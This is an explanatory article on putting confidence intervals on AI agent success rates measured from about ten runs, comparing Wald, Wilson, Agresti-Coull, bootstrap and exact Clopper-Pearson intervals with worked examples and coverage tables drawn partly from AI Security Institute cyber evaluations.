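# Reporting AI agent success rates from about ten runs: exact and Wilson intervals, and when the data support only a qualitative reading

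## What does "3 successes in 10 runs" measure?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps. It issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command until it finishes or runs out of budget. Evaluators measure how good an agent is at a task by running it several times and reporting the share of runs that succeed. Runs are slow and expensive, so evaluators often do only about ten. With so few runs, the observed share can differ a lot from the agent's true success rate by chance, and statisticians have had methods for quantifying this uncertainty since the 1920s.

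The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a typical result of this kind in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. The simulation has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours for it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added two more results on the same simulation. A newer checkpoint (a later version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The same post warns against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

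A *run*, which statisticians call a *trial*, is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, ending in success or failure. All the runs under one combination of conditions, such as one model on one task, make up a *cell*, so called because they usually share one cell of a results table. The three AISI results fill three cells. The *observed rate* is the number of successes, k, divided by the number of runs, n. Most readers want to know the *true success rate*, p, which is the share of successes the same agent would have over endlessly many runs under the same conditions. We can't observe p directly, and the observed rate from ten runs is only a rough estimate of it.

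The phrase "under the same conditions" matters because p depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. For example, evaluators cap how many tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) an agent may use, and the cap can change the success rate a lot. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Both would be true success rates, for different set-ups.

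### Why identical runs end differently

Part of the randomness is deliberate. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make every run the same.

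Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make an agent's runs identical in practice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on 500 software-repair tasks, with automated tests to decide whether each repair worked. Agents attempted each task ten times with every combination of three models, two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. Scores still varied at temperature 0, and the spread was at least as large as at the model's usual temperature in every configuration. The remaining randomness comes from small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how a server groups requests together. The agent's environment can add further differences through its tools and their timing.

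Such small differences can grow, because every token depends on all the text before it and one changed word can change the rest of the run. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same agent at temperature 0 that produced identical text for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the wording of the model's notes diverged slightly, and the first commands then differed too, with one run searching a single file and the other a whole directory. The run that searched one file put its repair in the wrong place and failed, while the other found the right place and succeeded.

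They expect the effect to grow with task length, since an early difference has more time to spread in a longer run. They didn't test that directly, but it is a plausible guess, and a 32-step simulation in which each run may use 100 million tokens is very long compared with their tasks.

### Why evaluators stop near ten

Money is the obvious reason for doing so few runs, though it is a weaker reason when there is only one cell to fill. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two of Anthropic's earlier models. Ten such runs come to about $850 and a hundred to about $8,500, which a government institute can presumably afford. But evaluations have many cells. In its work on token budgets, the AI Security Institute reported an average cost of only about $10 a run at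 a limit of 50 million tokens, and attributed the expense to running many tasks with several repeats each.

Larger token budgets also reduce the number of runs. In the April results, the AI Security Institute averaged three older models over 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens, but over only 5 runs each from 10 million to 100 million. The institute's *Optimal stopping* describes this more generally, noting that teams can afford fewer trials as each one gets more expensive, and that rapid model releases leave less time to run them.

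Each run also takes a long time. By December 2026, models had far surpassed the April results, but the number of runs had barely changed. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved a harder simulated network in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Ten runs at that pace would take 53 hours one after another, though evaluators with enough computing capacity can run them in parallel.

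In robotics, staff time often limits the number of trials. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested world models, which predict what a robot will sense next, using a real two-armed robot that either acted on the models' predictions or was trained on data made with them. The robot tried to pour water or wipe a table, with ten trials per condition. Six models, two tasks and two ways of using each model make 24 conditions and 240 physical attempts, each with real objects to put back afterwards. Jin and colleagues describe their physical tests, which used 10 to 20 trials per condition, as diagnostic probes, which seems fair.

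*LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also used ten runs, this time in simulation. It compared six systems that turn a written task description into a training set-up for a simulated robot, running each system ten times on each of five tasks, for 300 runs in total. Producing a set-up took between 3 and 24 minutes in the systems that were timed, so ten runs did not take days. But scoring required an expert. Whenever the trained robot missed its target, a researcher with robotics experience judged the design by hand, without knowing which system had produced it.

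Habit probably plays a part. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind a tool for ending evaluations early, treats an evaluation of 200 test items with ten repeats each as representative. Evaluators also know that small samples limit precision. The AI Security Institute wrote that the samples in its token-budget experiments were large enough to show the effect of bigger budgets but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

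### From a true rate to a score

The *binomial model* gives the chance of each possible score when the true rate is known. It assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't alter the chances of another, and that every run has the same probability of success, p. Jin and colleagues call this the "independent-binomial approximation" when they attach intervals to their robot trials. It is an approximation because real evaluations can break either assumption.

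Suppose a model has a true rate of 30%. The chance that it succeeds in the first three runs and fails in the other seven is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 for the successes, times 0.7 multiplied by itself seven times for the failures. That is about 0.0022. But the three successes could fall anywhere among the ten runs, and there are 120 ways to place them, all equally likely. So the chance of exactly 3 successes is 120 × 0.0022, or about 27%. In general:

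P(k successes in n runs) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs succeed. The table applies the formula to ten runs at three true success rates.

| Successes in 10 runs | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 23.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 26.7% | 11.7% |
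| 4 | 1.1% | 20.0% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 10.3% | 24.6% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 3.7% | 20.5% |
| 7 or more | under 0.1% | 1.1% | 17.2% |

A model with a true rate of 30% therefore scores something other than 3 out of 10 nearly three-quarters of the time. About 92% of its scores fall between 1 and 5. An evaluator who tested it twice and got 1 out of 10, then 5 out of 10, would have no reason to suspect that anything had changed.

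The row for 3 successes shows that a model that succeeds half the time gets this score in about 12% of cells, and a model that succeeds one time in ten gets it in about 6%. A true rate of 30% fits the score best, but an evaluator couldn't rule out 10% or 50% from this score alone.

The uncertainty in a success rate from ten runs depends on how many tasks each run covers. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score typically had a standard deviation (roughly, the usual distance from its average) of only 1.5 percentage points, but each score covered 500 tasks, so good luck on some tasks largely cancelled bad luck on others. Ten runs of that size would include 5,000 attempts. Ten runs of a single task include only ten, and if the true success rate is 30%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 14.5 points.

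### What the 95% in a confidence interval refers to

The binomial formula gives the probability of each score for a known p, but an evaluator knows the score and wants to estimate p. Evaluators usually do this with a *95% confidence interval*, a range computed from the data by a method meant to include the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. For 3 successes in 10 trials, Jin and colleagues report an interval from 10.8% to 60.3%, using a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927.

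The *coverage* of a method is how often its intervals actually contain the true rate for a given p and n, which can differ from how often they are meant to. It can be checked with the table above. If the true rate is again 30%, Wilson's intervals for 1 through 5 successes out of 10 all contain it, from the interval for 1 (1.8% to 40.4%) to the interval for 5 (23.7% to 76.3%). The interval for 0 successes ends at 27.8% and the one for 6 starts at 31.3%, so both miss 30%, as do the intervals for 7 or more. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when the model succeeds in 1 to 5 runs, which happens about 92% of the time.

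The same sum for a true rate of 50% gives a coverage of about 98%. Ten runs can produce only eleven scores, and so only eleven intervals. Coverage therefore jumps as the true rate changes and can't be exactly 95% at every rate.

The 95% in a 95% interval describes how often the method captures the true success rate over many experiments. It is not the probability that one particular interval contains that rate, though people very often read it that way. For example, a score of 0 out of 10 gives an interval from 0% to 27.8%. If evaluators tested only models with a true rate of 30%, about 3% of their cells would come out at 0 out of 10, and every one of those intervals would miss the true rate. If they tested only models that could not do the task at all, every cell would come out at 0 out of 10 and every interval would contain the true rate. The same interval therefore has a zero chance of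 being right in the first case and a 100% chance in the second.

The two cases differ in which models the evaluators had to begin with, and the ten runs contain no information about that. Bayesian statisticians add this information through a *prior*, a description of how plausible each true rate was before the test. Anyone who accepts the prior can then say "there is a 95% chance that the rate lies in here" about the resulting range, which is called a *credible interval*. The AI Security Institute uses credible intervals in its tool for deciding when to stop an evaluation.

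Some charts show the range of observed results, which is neither kind of interval. When the institute plots how far models get through the 32-step simulation, it shades the area between the worst and best runs at each token budget. Adding runs can only widen that band or leave it unchanged, whereas a confidence interval for the average generally narrows.

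## Why does the usual error-bar formula fail at ten runs, and how does Wilson's interval repair it?

Evaluators who put an error bar on a success rate mostly use the same formula: the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for tests of language models. Statisticians call the result the *Wald interval*, after Abraham Wald. Writing p̂ for the observed rate, k/n, it is:

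p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The formula relies on two approximations. First, it treats the observed rate as normally distributed, following a bell curve with 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. By the central limit theorem, this is roughly true for the average of many independent outcomes. Second, it estimates the standard deviation of the observed rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), by substituting the observed rate for the unknown true rate p. This estimate is called the *standard error*.

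Both approximations are good when n is large. Miller says the theorem applies to evaluations with many questions, and the smallest of the three tests in his worked example has 164. The formula is unreliable for a cell with ten runs.

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/10) = 0.145. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.284, so the interval runs from 1.6% to 58.4%, which is plausible. For 1 success in 10, it runs from −8.6% to 28.6%, which includes impossible negative success rates. For 0 in 10, the standard error is √(0 × 1/10) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would imply that the agent can never succeed. The same problem occurs at 10 in 10, where the interval runs from 100% to 100% and would rule out any future failure.

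The negative lower limit is mostly a cosmetic problem. Many people cut the interval off at zero, which is harmless but doesn't make it more likely to contain the true rate, since the true rate can't be negative. The collapse to zero width is much more serious.

### How often the Wald interval misses

The table shows the chance of each score for an agent whose true success rate is 10%, along with the Wald interval an evaluator would calculate from that score.

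| Successes in 10 runs | Chance at a true rate of 10% | Wald interval | Contains 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 0% to 0% | No |
| 1 | 38.7% | −8.6% to 28.6% | Yes |
| 2 | 19.4% | −4.8% to 44.8% | Yes |
| 3 | 5.7% | 1.6% to 58.4% | Yes |
| 4 | 1.1% | 9.6% to 70.4% | Yes |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | Starts at 19.0% or higher | No |

The chances in the "yes" rows add up to a coverage of about 65%. The nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true rate in more than a third of cells, nearly always because the agent happened to fail all ten runs.

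The same calculation gives 84% coverage for a true rate of 30%. At 50%, the most favourable rate for a symmetric formula, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, put the coverage at 89.1%. Coverage is much worse near 0% and 100%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated samples of ten with a true rate of 95% and found that Wald intervals contained that rate only 40% of the time. Anglin was studying text classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for agents. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time gets a perfect ten in about 60% of cells, for which the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

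Student's t-distribution, which replaces 1.96 with a larger number for small samples (2.26 for ten runs), doesn't help when all the runs succeed or all fail, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval still has no width. At a true success rate of 10%, coverage stays at 65%.

### Why the textbook rules don't rescue it

Brown and colleagues found six conditions in 11 popular textbooks for when the Wald interval is supposed to be safe. The first requires the expected numbers of successes and failures, np and n(1 − p), both to be at least 5, or at least 10 in stricter books. The second sets the same threshold for np(1 − p), and the third replaces p in the first condition with the observed rate. The fourth requires the range within three standard errors of the observed rate to exclude 0 and 1. The fifth requires n to be "quite large", and the sixth requires it to be at least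 50 unless p is very small.

These rules almost always rule out the usual formula at ten runs. With n = 10, np(1 − p) can't exceed 2.5. The expected numbers of successes and failures both reach 5 only if the true rate is exactly 50%, and even then the formula's coverage is 89%, short of the intended 95%. Only a score of 5 out of 10 passes the three-standard-errors check.

The evaluator also can't check a rule that depends on p, because p is what they are trying to estimate. They could check the observed rate instead, but Brown and colleagues argue that this makes no sense as a guarantee of coverage. Coverage describes a method over all the scores an agent might get, so selecting the scores that pass the check afterwards can't improve it.

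Adding runs doesn't reliably raise the Wald interval's coverage. For a true rate of 50%, Brown and colleagues calculated a coverage of 95.1% with 17 runs, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. The 40-run case easily meets the usual thresholds for expected successes and failures, with 20 of each. With 100 runs, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%. Coverage jumps like this for any ordinary interval because scores come in whole numbers, but the Wald interval's coverage fluctuates around a level well below 95%.

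### What simulations show

Coverage measured at one true rate may not be typical of other rates, so Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) averaged over many in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* ("CLT" is the central limit theorem). They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 outcomes), for a total of 80,000. They then computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

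In the small datasets, the Wald interval contained the true rate much less often than its stated level. Even with 100 outcomes, its 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian one stayed close to the stated level at every dataset size, while the exact interval was wider than necessary.

If true success rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, all eleven scores from 0 to 10 are equally likely in ten runs. The Wald interval has zero width at scores of 0 and 10, so it misses the true rate in those cases, and its average coverage can't exceed 9 in 11, or 82%. The intervals for the other nine scores sometimes miss too, which lowers the average to about 77%.

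The set-up favours the Bayesian method, because the true rates were evenly spread, as the method's prior assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small datasets, though the problem shrank quickly as data accumulated. Wilson's interval has no prior, so the set-up doesn't favour it in this way. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the choice hardly matters, because the Bayesian interval with an even prior runs from 10.9% to 61.0%, within a percentage point of Wilson's at both ends.

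These failures also occur in real results. Bowyer and colleagues drew error bars for a 20-question LangChain benchmark in which language-model agents spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the Wald intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

### Why the bootstrap is no better

A popular alternative, the *bootstrap*, uses repeated random sampling instead of a formula. The computer draws ten outcomes at random from the ten observed, putting each back before the next draw, and records the success rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the recorded rates. Miller describes bootstrapping as common in AI evaluation but considers it unnecessary in simple cases.

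For a success rate, the bootstrap has the same flaw as the Wald formula, because it also uses the observed rate in place of the true one. If all ten runs failed, every resample consists of ten failures, and the interval is again 0% to 0%. If three succeeded, each draw has a 30% chance of being a success, so resampling simulates an agent whose true rate is exactly 30%. Drawing more resamples adds no information about runs that never took place. In Anglin's simulation of ten outcomes at a true rate of 95%, bootstrap intervals included that rate 38% of the time, slightly less often than Wald intervals.

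Arawjo (2026) ran a larger comparison in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* to choose the default methods for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations of pass-or-fail data used twelve true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true value. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals computed from 15 outcomes.

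| Method | Simulated data | Real benchmark data |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 84.9% |
| Student's t | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Bootstrap (middle 95% of resamples) | 69.4% | 85.5% |
| Bootstrap-t (rescales each resample) | 59.8% | 73.2% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 96.1% |

The simulated figures are worse, probably because half of the twelve rates are at most 10 points from 0% or 100%. Real benchmark scores are presumably less extreme on average, but an agent's success rate on a single task can easily be that extreme, since many tasks are either far beyond a model's ability or well within it. In the worst single setting of the simulation, Wald and ordinary bootstrap intervals each covered the true rate 17% of the time, while Wilson's covered it 91% of the time. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for any sample smaller than 100.

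### Wilson's repair

Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, kept the normal curve but calculated the standard error from each possible true rate p, as √(p(1 − p)/n), instead of estimating it from the observed rate. His interval contains every p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 times that standard error of p.

Take 3 out of 10 again, and compare two candidates that are equally far from the observed 30%:

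- If the true rate were 50%, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5/10) = 0.158. The observed rate is 0.2 away, or 1.26 standard errors, so 50% stays in.
- If the true rate were 10%, the standard error would be √(0.1 × 0.9/10) = 0.095. The same distance of 0.2 is now 2.11 standard errors, so 10% drops out.

After 3 successes in 10 runs, the Wald interval uses the same standard error, 0.145, for possible true success rates of 10% and 50%, and includes both. But an agent's scores vary more when its true success rate is 50% than when it is 10%, so a result 20 points from the true rate is less surprising at 50%.

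Nobody has to test every candidate, because the limits of the interval are the two values of p that lie exactly 1.96 of their own standard errors away. With z for 1.96, they satisfy:

(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives a quadratic equation:

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² = 0

For 3 out of 10, n is 10, p̂ is 0.3 and z² is 3.84. The equation becomes:

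13.84p² − 9.84p + 0.9 = 0

The usual formula for quadratics then gives p = (9.84 ± √(9.84² − 4 × 13.84 × 0.9)) / (2 × 13.84). The square root comes to 6.86, so the two solutions are 0.108 and 0.603, the limits that Jin and colleagues reported for 3 successes in 10 robot trials. In general form:

(p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ± (z / (1 + z²/n)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

The extra z² terms fix both visible defects. When p̂ is 0, the square root still contains z²/4n², so the interval keeps some width (0 out of 10 gives 0% to 27.8%). The limits also can't go below 0% or above 100%, because a candidate rate of 0% or 100% has a standard error of zero and is included only if the observed rate equals it. Coverage improves as well: when the true rate is 10%, it is about 93% for Wilson's interval, compared with 65% for the Wald interval.

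Wilson's interval is surprisingly little wider than the Wald interval at ten runs, averaging 43.5 percentage points across the eleven possible scores compared with 42.8. The Wald interval is wider than necessary for 5 out of 10, at 62 points compared with Wilson's 53, yet has zero width for 0 and 10 out of 10.

### Why the centre moves towards one half

Wilson's interval for 3 out of 10 reaches 30 points above the observed rate of 30% but only 19 points below it, so its midpoint is 35.6%. Standard errors are largest for candidates near 50% and shrink towards 0% and 100%, so candidates on the 50% side of the observed rate can be further from it and still be included. The method does not assume that agents tend to succeed half the time.

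The size of the shift has a neat interpretation, which Anglin also describes. The midpoint is a weighted average of the observed rate and one half:

midpoint = p̂ × n/(n + z²) + ½ × z²/(n + z²)

With ten runs, the weights on the observed rate and one half are 72% and 28%, so the midpoint is 0.72 × 0.3 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.356. The agent would have this success rate if it had done another 3.84 runs and succeeded in half of them. With 100 runs, the weight on one half is under 4%, and Wilson's interval and the Wald interval nearly coincide unless the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%. The midpoint is only a by-product of the two limits, so an evaluator should report the result as 3 out of 10, or 30%, and plot the point there with a lopsided error bar.

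### Adding two successes and two failures

In 1998 Alan Agresti and Brent Coull turned this interpretation into a shortcut. Since 3.84 is close to 4, one can add two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data and apply the ordinary Wald formula. A score of 3 out of 10 becomes 5 out of 14, and the interval is 10.6% to 60.8%, less than a percentage point from Wilson's at either end.

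The approximation is less accurate near 0% and 100%. Treating 0 out of 10 as 2 out of 14 gives an interval from −4.0% to 32.6%, so the lower limit must again be cut off at zero, and the upper limit is about 5 points higher than Wilson's. The resulting interval is cautious, but much better than the usual formula's 0% to 0%. A similar adjustment works for the bootstrap. Anglin added one success and one failure before resampling, and coverage was at or above 95% at every rate and sample size tested.

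Experts differ a little on which interval to prefer. Anglin recommends Agresti and Coull's as the default because it is simple and covers well. Brown and colleagues recommend it only for more than 40 observations, because it is noticeably longer than the alternatives in small samples. For 40 or fewer, they recommend Wilson's or a similar Bayesian interval. Their advice seems better for ten runs. The simplicity of Agresti and Coull's interval matters little when SciPy, a standard Python library, computes Wilson's in one line, though it is still handy for checking someone else's error bars with a calculator.

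## How does the exact interval work, and should it be preferred to Wilson's?

Wilson's interval uses the right standard error for each candidate rate, but it still relies on the normal curve, which is smooth and symmetric. Scores out of ten are whole numbers, and their distribution is lopsided unless the true rate is 50%. The binomial formula gives the exact chance of every score, so with so few runs there is no need to approximate. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, based an interval on those chances and published charts of its limits. Statisticians call it the *Clopper-Pearson interval* or the *exact interval*.

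### Testing every candidate rate

Both intervals come from *test inversion*, which means testing every possible true rate against the observed score and keeping the rates that pass. They differ only in the test they use.

If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, a low true rate looks doubtful if it would make 3 or more successes very unlikely. The chance of 3 or more successes is 1.2% at a true rate of 5% and 7.0% at a true rate of 10%. The lower limit is 6.7%, the rate at which this chance is 2.5%.

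For high candidate rates, we calculate the chance of 3 or fewer successes. It falls from 5.5% at a true rate of 60% to 2.5% at 65.2% and 1.1% at 70%. The test uses a cutoff of 2.5% at each end because it splits the 5% allowance for error equally. The exact interval for 3 out of 10 therefore runs from 6.7% to 65.2%.

For k successes in n runs, the limits are the solutions for p of two equations:

Lower limit: P(k or more successes in n runs) = 0.025

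Upper limit: P(k or fewer successes in n runs) = 0.025

Each left-hand side is a sum of binomial probabilities. If all the runs fail, the first equation has no solution and the lower limit is 0%. If all succeed, the upper limit is 100%.

The test uses the chance of 3 or more successes, rather than exactly 3, because the chance of any single score shrinks as runs are added, even when the candidate rate is correct. For example, an agent with a true rate of 30% has less than a 9% chance of succeeding in exactly 30 of 100 runs.

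Wilson's interval excludes a true rate of 10%, while the exact interval includes it. At that rate, 3 successes is 2.11 standard errors above the expected number. The normal curve gives a 1.7% chance of a result at least that high, but the actual chance is 7.0%.

Most of that gap comes from treating whole numbers as points on a smooth curve. The bar for 3 successes stretches from 2.5 to 3.5, so the tail should start at 2.5, and the normal curve then gives 5.7%. This adjustment is called a *continuity correction*. Applied to Wilson's interval, it gives 8.1% to 64.6% for 3 out of 10, close to the exact limits.

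### Computing the limits

The two equations have no simple solution for most scores, but an identity turns them into a standard lookup. We can simulate ten runs by drawing ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and counting each number below p as a success. There are at least 3 successes exactly when the third-smallest number is below p. So the lower limit for 3 out of 10 is the value of p for which the third-smallest number has a 2.5% chance of being below p.

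The third-smallest of ten such numbers follows a *beta distribution*, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, here 3 and 8. In general:

Lower limit = the 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

Upper limit = the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

The Bayesian interval with an even prior also uses beta distributions. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, showed that the exact interval is essentially this Bayesian interval with the prior taken out. For 3 out of 10, the exact lower limit equals the Bayesian lower limit for 2 out of 9, with one success deleted. The exact upper limit equals the Bayesian upper limit for 3 out of 9, with one failure deleted. Deleting a success moves the lower limit down and deleting a failure moves the upper limit up, so the exact interval is wider than the Bayesian interval for all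 10 runs.

In Python, after importing `binomtest` from `scipy.stats`, one line returns both intervals:

```python
[binomtest(3, 10).proportion_ci(0.95, method=m) for m in ("wilson", "exact")]
```

SciPy uses the exact method if the user doesn't name one.

### All eleven outcomes

Ten runs have only eleven possible scores, so one table covers them all. It shows calculated 95% intervals and their widths in percentage points.

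| Successes in 10 runs | Wilson interval | Width | Exact interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 27.8% | 27.8 | 0% to 30.8% | 30.8 |
| 1 | 1.8% to 40.4% | 38.6 | 0.3% to 44.5% | 44.2 |
| 2 | 5.7% to 51.0% | 45.3 | 2.5% to 55.6% | 53.1 |
| 3 | 10.8% to 60.3% | 49.5 | 6.7% to 65.2% | 58.6 |
| 4 | 16.8% to 68.7% | 51.9 | 12.2% to 73.8% | 61.6 |
| 5 | 23.7% to 76.3% | 52.7 | 18.7% to 81.3% | 62.6 |
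| 6 | 31.3% to 83.2% | 51.9 | 26.2% to 87.8% | 61.6 |
| 7 | 39.7% to 89.2% | 49.5 | 34.8% to 93.3% | 58.6 |
| 8 | 49.0% to 94.3% | 45.3 | 44.4% to 97.5% | 53.1 |
| 9 | 59.6% to 98.2% | 38.6 | 55.5% to 99.7% | 44.2 |
| 10 | 72.2% to 100% | 27.8 | 69.2% to 100% | 30.8 |

With ten runs, both methods give very wide intervals. A score of 5 out of 10 is compatible with true success rates from about 24% to 76% by Wilson's method, or 19% to 81% by the exact method, so the agent might usually fail or usually succeed. Even a score of 8 out of 10 doesn't establish that the agent succeeds more often than it fails, since both intervals start below 50% and rise entirely above it only with 9 or more successes.

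The choice of method matters less than the number of runs, but it isn't negligible. The exact interval is wider than Wilson's at every score, by 3 percentage points at 0 or 10 successes and by 10 points at 5. Averaged over the eleven possible scores, the exact interval is 50.8 points wide and Wilson's is 43.5.

### Why "exact" doesn't mean 95%

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) explains that the interval is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. Its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate and usually well above that, so "exact" describes the probabilities, not the coverage.

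The reason is that successes come in whole numbers. At a true rate of 30%, the scores whose intervals contain 30% form an unbroken block, and the coverage is that block's total chance. Four of the possible blocks are:

- Scores 1 to 5 have a total chance of 92.4%.
- Scores 0 to 5 have a total chance of 95.3%.
- Scores 1 to 6 have a total chance of 96.1%.
- Scores 0 to 6 have a total chance of 98.9%.

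None of these blocks, nor any other, has a total chance of exactly 95%. Park and Leemis (2019), in *Ensemble confidence intervals for binomial proportions*, plotted the total chance of every possible block of scores in ten runs against the true rate. At each rate, any method's coverage must lie on one of those curves, so no method can cover exactly 95% everywhere. The only way around this is to add randomness to the interval itself, but then two evaluators with identical data could report different limits.

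With ten runs and a true success rate of 30%, Wilson's interval contains the true rate for scores of 1 to 5, and the exact interval contains it for scores of 0 to 6. Scores of 0 to 5 have a combined chance of 95.3%, which would satisfy the 95% guarantee, but the exact method also limits the error at each end to 2.5%. A score of 0 has a 2.8% chance, slightly over that limit, so the method must include it. Scores of 6 or more have a combined chance of 4.7%, so it must include 6 as well. Scores of 7 or more have a combined chance of only 1.1%, so the method excludes them.

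The same calculation at other true rates gives these coverages for ten runs.

| True success rate | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 84.2% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 91.4% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| 20% | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| 30% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

When the true rate is 50%, the two methods have the same coverage, because their intervals contain the true rate for the same scores (2 to 8). Averaged over all true rates, Wilson's coverage is 95.4% and the exact interval's is 98.4%. With ten runs, the exact interval's coverage never falls below 96.1%, so evaluators who ask for 95% confidence get more than that, with wider intervals as a result.

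Wilson's coverage is lowest when the true rate is very low or very high. Its interval for 1 success in 10 runs starts at 1.79%. If the true rate is just below that, only the intervals for cells with no successes contain it, and those make up 83.5% of cells. Just above 1.79%, the intervals for cells with one success also contain the true rate, and coverage jumps to 98.7%. The same dip occurs just above 98.2%. Between 10% and 90%, coverage stays above 91.5%.

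The dip usually does little harm, because most of the intervals that miss the true rate start only slightly above it. A reader who sees "1.8% to 40.4%" for an agent with a true rate of 1.7% hasn't been badly misled. The dip matters more if someone relies on the lower limit as proof that the agent succeeds at least 1.8% of the time. Brown and colleagues offer a correction that reduces the lower limit from 1.8% to 0.5% for 1 out of 10, and from 5.7% to about 3.6% for 2 out of 10. They concede that such corrections are somewhat ad hoc.

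### What the guarantee costs

Thulin calculated that the exact interval is wider than Wilson's by about 1/n on average, and that this difference barely depends on the true rate or the confidence level. For 1,000 runs, the difference is a tenth of a percentage point. For ten runs, the formula gives 10 points, but it is meant for larger samples, and the actual average difference is 7.3 points.

The exact interval's extra width can also be expressed as the number of extra runs needed to offset it. Thulin found that for an average width of 5 points, the exact method needs about 40 more observations than the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method that performs much like Wilson's. That is a small addition to the roughly 1,500 observations that such a narrow interval requires at a true rate of 50%. The number of extra runs is roughly 2 divided by the target width as a proportion, so a width of 50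 points requires about 4 more, which is a lot for an evaluator with only ten. For example, the exact interval for 7 successes in 14 runs is 53.9 points wide, still slightly wider than Wilson's interval for 5 in 10.

### The argument over guaranteed coverage

Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless coverage must never fall below the stated level. They argue that readers already take "95%" to mean "about 95%", because most statistical models only approximate reality and many modern methods reach their stated coverage only approximately. By that standard, a method with 99% coverage is as inaccurate as one with 91% coverage, and it gives wider intervals.

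Several statisticians disagreed in the discussion published with the paper. George Casella objected to presenting Wilson's interval as a 95% interval, writing that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta rejected the idea that too much coverage is as bad as too little. They asked whether anyone would rather hire a fortune teller who is less accurate than advertised than one who is more accurate.

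The two sides were partly arguing about different intervals. Casella, Corcoran and Mehta mainly defended shorter intervals that also guarantee coverage, and Casella suggested the continuity correction as a simple fix for Wilson's. Brown and colleagues replied that the corrected interval is very conservative, and that even so, nobody has proved it always reaches 95% coverage.

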